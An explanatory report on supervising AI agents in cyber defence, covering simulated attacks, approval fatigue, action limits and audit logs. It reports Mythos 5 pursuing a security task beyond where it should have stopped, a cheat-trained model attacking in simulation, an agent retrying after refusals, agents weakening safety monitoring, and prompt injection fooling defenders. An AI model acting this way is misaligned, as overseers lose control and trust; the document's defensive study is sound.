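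Training experiments provide more direct evidence. Anthropic had developed exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but it left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the version without them easier to use. On a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, a copy trained with more exercises of this kind had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, no ordinary Claude model attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. All the models faced the same test environment, so training must have made the difference.

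A serious weakness of these experiments is that whenever Mythos 5 acted harmfully in the simulated tests, it had correctly written that the systems or the people were fake. The software running those tests also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't predict how often it would occur in normal use. In the replays, models had to continue from another model's actions, which they might never have taken themselves. Comparisons between models are more informative than any single rate.

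Anthropic's judgement of misalignment is convincing for Mythos 5 and less so for the others. It also goes against the company's own interest, since its July account was kinder to its models, and Anthropic now calls the training decision a mistake. "Misaligned" here means that the model pursued its task past the point where it should have stopped. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide the evidence. An instruction such as "test only this server" can't reliably prevent a model from going too far in this way.

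Most developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can change what surrounds it. The most important change is to isolate the agent. Giving it a way to end an impossible task may also help. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a command for doing this, and a promise that using it would carry no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

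## Can people supervise agents that take defensive action?

Isolating an agent works well for a security test, but an agent that defends a company's network has to act on machines that people are using. It might disconnect a laptop, block an outside address or shut down a program, sometimes within a minute of the first alarm. Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if that person has time to check each request and still checks carefully after a hundred of them.

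### Blocking too late and blocking wrongly

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) simulated an attack on a small company network, modelled on the DarkSide ransomware attacks. The attacker infected one machine and stole nothing when a defensive agent blocked the attacker's server in time, but infected seven machines and stole four files when there was no block.

A mistaken block also does harm, and ordinary traffic often looks like an attack. A machine that contacts the same outside server every few minutes may be running malware that is checking for commands, or it may be checking for software updates. A large outgoing transfer could be theft or the nightly backup.

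Suppose an alert is a real attack with probability p, that ignoring a real attack costs L, and that wrongly blocking legitimate work costs W. If a block always stops the attack, blocking is cheaper on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × W.

If ignoring an attack does 50 times as much harm as a wrong block, the agent should block whenever the probability of an attack, p, is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the two are equally harmful, it should block only when p is above 50%. An agent therefore needs much stronger evidence to cut off a hospital's patient records than to cut off one laptop.

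### Ten attacks among 10,000 alerts

Real attacks are rare among alerts, so p is usually lower than the detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose a security team receives 10,000 alerts in a day, of which 10 are real attacks. Its detector flags 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts:

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
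| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector flags an average of 109.4 alerts a day, of which 9.5 are real attacks, so a flagged alert has an 8.7% chance of being an attack. An agent that blocked everything the detector flagged would interrupt legitimate work about 100 times a day. By the formula above, this would still do less harm than blocking nothing if an ignored attack did at least 10.5 times as much harm as a wrong block.

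Flagging 99% of attacks would raise the share of real attacks among flagged alerts only to 9.0%, whereas reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Running the flagged alerts through a second detector with the original error rates would raise it to 90% if the two detectors' errors were independent. Their errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a backup that resembles theft closely enough to trigger a false alarm in one detector may well trigger one in the other.

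People could check the flagged alerts instead. At ten minutes each, 110 alerts take about 18 hours, or more than two working days for one analyst. Alerts also come in bursts and at night, so an analyst may have to check dozens of harmless ones before reaching a real attack.

### Playbooks, trained defenders and language model agents

Security teams have long automated some responses with playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps for each kind of alert. The scripted triage flow is a playbook with model calls in it. Researchers have also built defenders with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns from a numerical reward. Language model agents are the newest option.

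| | Playbook | Trained defender | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses an action | Rules that people wrote | A policy learned by trial and error | A model reads the evidence and proposes a response |
| Speed | Immediate | Very fast | Seconds to minutes |
| On a new network | Someone edits the rules | It usually needs retraining | It needs a new description of the network |
| Reason for an action | The rule itself | Hard to recover from the learned weights | A written explanation, which may be wrong |

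In one PocketAgents run, an infected web server was sending traffic to two ports on the same outside machine. One carried ordinary monitoring data, and the other connected malware to the attacker. A rule based on the machine's address would have either cut off the monitoring or missed the malware. The agent compared the programs and ports and blocked only the malicious connection. A rule blocking that port would also have worked, but someone would have had to know the port in advance.

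Most comparisons of trained defenders and language models use CybORG, a simulator in which defenders protect a network while ordinary users try to work. In its CAGE 4 scenario, five defenders share the network and lose points when users can't reach a service, whether an attacker or a defender caused the outage. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compared a team that ran on GPT-4o-mini with one trained by reinforcement learning. The trained team averaged −493 points and the language model team averaged −2,547, where zero is best. Experiments averaged 45 seconds with the trained team and 78 minutes with the language model team.

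Against one attacker, the language model team scored worse than having no defenders. Castro and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which measures lost service rather than how much of the network the attacker controls. That's a reasonable complaint, but lost service is a real harm of bad defence. The model also made mistakes that a better scaffold might have prevented. It sometimes misidentified which defender had sent a warning. When the prompt didn't define the action "Remove", the model treated it as disconnecting a machine, although it deletes malicious programs.

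A later study appears to contradict this result, but the two tests differed. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) found that a security model with eight billion parameters beat a trained defender in a modified version of an earlier CybORG scenario. That defender was a standard baseline, whereas Castro and colleagues used one of the best entries in the CAGE 4 competition. Tholl and colleagues also revised their prompt repeatedly until it scored well in the simulator, while Castro and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the model how the simulator calculated scores. Both studies used small models, so their results are weak evidence of how today's best models would do.

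Tholl and colleagues' more useful finding may be a way around the speed problem. They trained a network of only 64,910 parameters to copy the language model's choices, and after 240 practice episodes it did about as well as the model. A company could use a slow model to develop the defence and a fast one to carry it out. But the copy inherits the slow model's mistakes and gives no reasons for its actions.

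### What happens when the attacker adapts?

*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested a strong team of trained defenders in CAGE 4 against several kinds of automated attacker. The most successful attackers combined a language model, which chose a goal about every 20 steps, with a trained controller that picked each action. Four versions of this combination compromised at least one machine in 91% to 100% of 200 episodes. The best language model alone did so in 30%, and the trained controller alone never did.

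These numbers look bad for the defenders, but an attack counts as successful if it compromises just one machine. The defenders restore a machine only after they find malicious files on it, so they may lose a machine briefly and still contain the attack. The controllers also trained extensively against this team. Few attackers could practise that long on a real company's network without anyone noticing, though they could practise on their own copy of a commercial product. The controller's failure when working alone is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because Shaikh and colleagues didn't tune its rewards for that.

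All of these tests took place in a simulator. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US Army Cyber Institute, calls the difference between simulated and real networks the most pressing limitation of autonomous defence. On a real network, defenders see only part of what is happening, often late and mixed with irrelevant activity. Many trained defensive agents also have a fixed number of inputs and actions, so adding machines or a new kind of response can require retraining them.

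### An agent that can only request listed actions

PocketAgents limits what a language model can do with its conclusions. Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of searches it may make. A prompt explains how to investigate, and a context file describes the network, including trusted addresses and expected services. The model can search a read-only store of network records but has no command line. It ends by writing a report, and ordinary code decides what happens next:

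1. The code checks that the report has the right format and all the required fields.
2. It checks that the requested action is on the manifest's list.
3. If the report confirms an attack, it carries out the action and records the result.

Another check would require the target to appear in the records the model searched. Barbieri and colleagues did this check only after the runs, but it could also be done before each action.

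In tests, one agent looked for malware receiving commands from outside the network, and another looked for stolen data leaving it. Both could request only one action, a network block. Each agent ran three times with each of three models. Of the 18 trials, 13 led to a valid block that contained the attack, four failed the format check, and one ended with a valid report that didn't confirm an attack. The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, and all targeted the attacker's server. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o-mini in two.

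The strict format check prevents wrong actions but can also cause the scaffold to miss necessary ones. In one failed run, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight well-formed reports in earlier replies but left the report out of its final one, so the scaffold did nothing and the attack spread to seven machines. Barbieri and colleagues defend ignoring earlier reports because the model might have changed its conclusion since then. The scaffold could instead tell the model what was wrong and ask for the report again, as Joshi recommends for malformed tool calls.

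Every trial contained a real attack, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would block harmless activity. In the example of 10,000 alerts, trials like these would cover the 10 attacks but none of the 9,990 harmless alerts that cause most of the trouble. The experiment also ran each combination only three times, always on the same attack scenario, which is too few runs to estimate success rates precisely.

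The list of allowed actions limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't ensure that its decisions are right. An attacker could use prompt injection or faked traffic to make an important server look infected, and the defender's agent might then block it. The agent's request would have the right format, name a listed action and refer to a real machine. Vinay (2025) makes the same point about fixed-format tools in general in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, saying that the most frequent errors are still in interpreting the evidence.

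### How carefully do people approve?

A person could catch such an error, but probably not if permission requests come often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. So Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run.

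The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's second model blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a person to the automatic review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it published the figures to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them less careful than an analyst protecting a real network. The comparison also omits how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, which is half of the problem in cyber defence. But the differences are very large, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from fatigue.

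People supervise agents better when bad requests are more common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending emails and making payments. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, one relied on a model's review, and one set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

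The standing rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than the model's review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under standing rules. The reported counts imply that standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, so approving each action must have blocked about 60%. This is much better than 13.6%, but it still let through two in five excessive actions, even though participants had only 18 to check.

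Some approvals fail because the request doesn't contain the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Refusing a request can also cause problems, as when an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described an agent that tried another approach after several refusals, leaving the user unsure whether it still respected the limit.

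None of these people were defending a network. Security analysts are used to false alarms and may be more suspicious, but they also work under more time pressure. If analysts approved 97% of the blocks proposed for the 110 flagged alerts, they would allow about 97 wrong blocks a day. To be useful, they would have to reject most of the agent's proposals and still recognise the few real attacks.

### Before each action, only for risky ones, or afterwards?

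Requiring a person to approve each action gives them the most chances to intervene in principle, but it is too slow for an attack that spreads within minutes, and it encourages careless approval. The reviewer can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses. If an office has two internet connections, blocking one may be harmless, but blocking the other an hour later takes the office offline. An analyst who sees each request separately might reasonably approve both.

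One alternative is to ask only about risky actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Code blocks the forbidden ones, runs the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For a defensive agent, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Damage if it is wrong | Rule |
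|---|---|---|---|
| Open a case for an analyst | Yes | Very little | Run it |
| Block an outside address for 15 minutes | Yes, it expires | Usually small | Run it and tell an analyst |
| Disconnect the server that takes orders | Yes, but not the lost sales | Large | Ask first |
| Erase and reinstall a machine | No | Large, and evidence is lost | Ask first or forbid it |

Short, automatic blocks look like the best compromise when minutes matter, because they slow the attacker and give a person time to think. PocketAgents doesn't yet support them. Wrong blocks would still be disruptive, since 100 a day at 15 minutes each add up to 25 hours of interrupted connections. Actions can also be sorted into the wrong category. Blocking an outside address belongs in a higher category if half the company uses a service there, but a general rule may put it in a lower one.

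*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and others that ask for help when the agent's confidence is low. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they seem to pay more attention to plans. They may also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the design, so the difference doesn't prove that they notice more dangers. An agent that investigates an attack also has to change its plan as it learns more. Asking for help depends on the agent knowing when it is likely to be wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found little progress on that in one of their two benchmarks.

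Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards doesn't delay the response to an attack, and it lets analysts look for patterns across many decisions. But it can't recover stolen files or lost sales. It works best for frequent, reversible actions, where a review can lead to a better rule before the next alert.

### When the evidence is wrong

Reviewers of an agent's work need access to the original evidence, because a fluent report can hide an early mistake. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains of models that write financial analyses. In one example, the chain started with an invented figure. A later model calculated an 8.3% increase from it, and another turned the increase into a story about supply problems. The final reviewer, also a model, approved the report. It had no source documents and could check only whether the text was consistent. The share of false claims that survived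 was 60.7% without any review and 58.4% with a review at the end.

Intelligence analysts, who work out who is behind an attack and what they may do next, face a similar danger. Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, built a team of agents and concluded that the system didn't work, despite sensible precautions. The agent that collected material had to copy it word for word and didn't know what question the other agents were trying to answer, so it couldn't select evidence to fit a conclusion. Each source also had a trust score that stayed with its information until the final analysis.

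*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) traces a working agent system's report about a nonexistent industry crisis to a single malformed character. Every component ran without an error, so ordinary monitoring detected nothing. In another case, the system stored an automatic alert as if it were part of the conversation. The model then answered an unrelated question by telling the user to give a background program full access to the disk, advice that a hurried analyst might well have followed.

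George (2026) reports in *the next national security challenge is research integrity* that outside researchers found AI-generated or otherwise faulty references even in official threat reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. By one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were wrong. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) recommends that models collect and sort material while analysts review it at set points, with a record of where each piece came from. Such a record would have helped with the financial reports, where the reviewer had nothing to compare the figures with.

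### Who is responsible for a wrong block?

Suppose a defensive agent mistakes the nightly backup for data theft and blocks it, and a disk fails the next morning. The model may have misread the evidence, the scaffold may have cut off the line that identified the backup, or the operator may have forgotten to list the backup server as trusted. The model maker, the scaffold builder and the operator each controlled part of the outcome. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) describes how, in systems that pass work from one model to another, people can usually see the failure but not where it began.

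A useful log therefore has to preserve more than the final action:

| Record | What it can reveal | Who could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, full prompt and replies | The model ignored a backup server that was listed as trusted | The model maker, or whoever chose the model |
| Every version of the network description | Nobody had listed the backup server | The operator |
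| Searches and their complete results | The scaffold removed the relevant line | The scaffold builder |
| Requested action and action carried out | The scaffold blocked a different machine | The scaffold builder |
| Who approved, what they saw and for how long | The analyst had four seconds and no mention of the backup | The operator and the scaffold builder |

Without the fourth record, people may blame the model for the scaffold's mistake, as they did when Windows shells altered correct commands. A company that lacks the last record could blame an analyst who had no realistic chance to catch the error. PocketAgents keeps many of these records and sorts each run by its outcome. If the report had the wrong format, someone needs to fix the prompt or the code that reads the report. When the model received the evidence but didn't confirm an attack, the evidence and the model's judgement both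 need examining.

The agent must not be able to change its own log. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A separate program should write the log and store it where the agent's accounts cannot access it. Barbieri and colleagues also published a digital fingerprint of each run's records, which reveals later changes as long as nobody can replace the fingerprint too.

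A good log can show what went wrong without settling who is legally liable. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that existing rules assume a human decision-maker and that no organisation has specifically addressed the new problems of autonomous AI. They write that US presidential orders have encouraged AI in cyber defence but created no new policies, laws or authorities for its use in cyber operations. They suggest starting from the EU's AI regulation and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Both are general, so a security team would still have to decide which blocks need approval and how long they may last.

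The NCSC's advice to constrain language models with ordinary code already applies to defensive agents, so the claim that nobody has addressed the new problems is slightly overstated. Following this advice means that people set the permitted actions, protected machines and time limits before an attack, when they have time to think about them.
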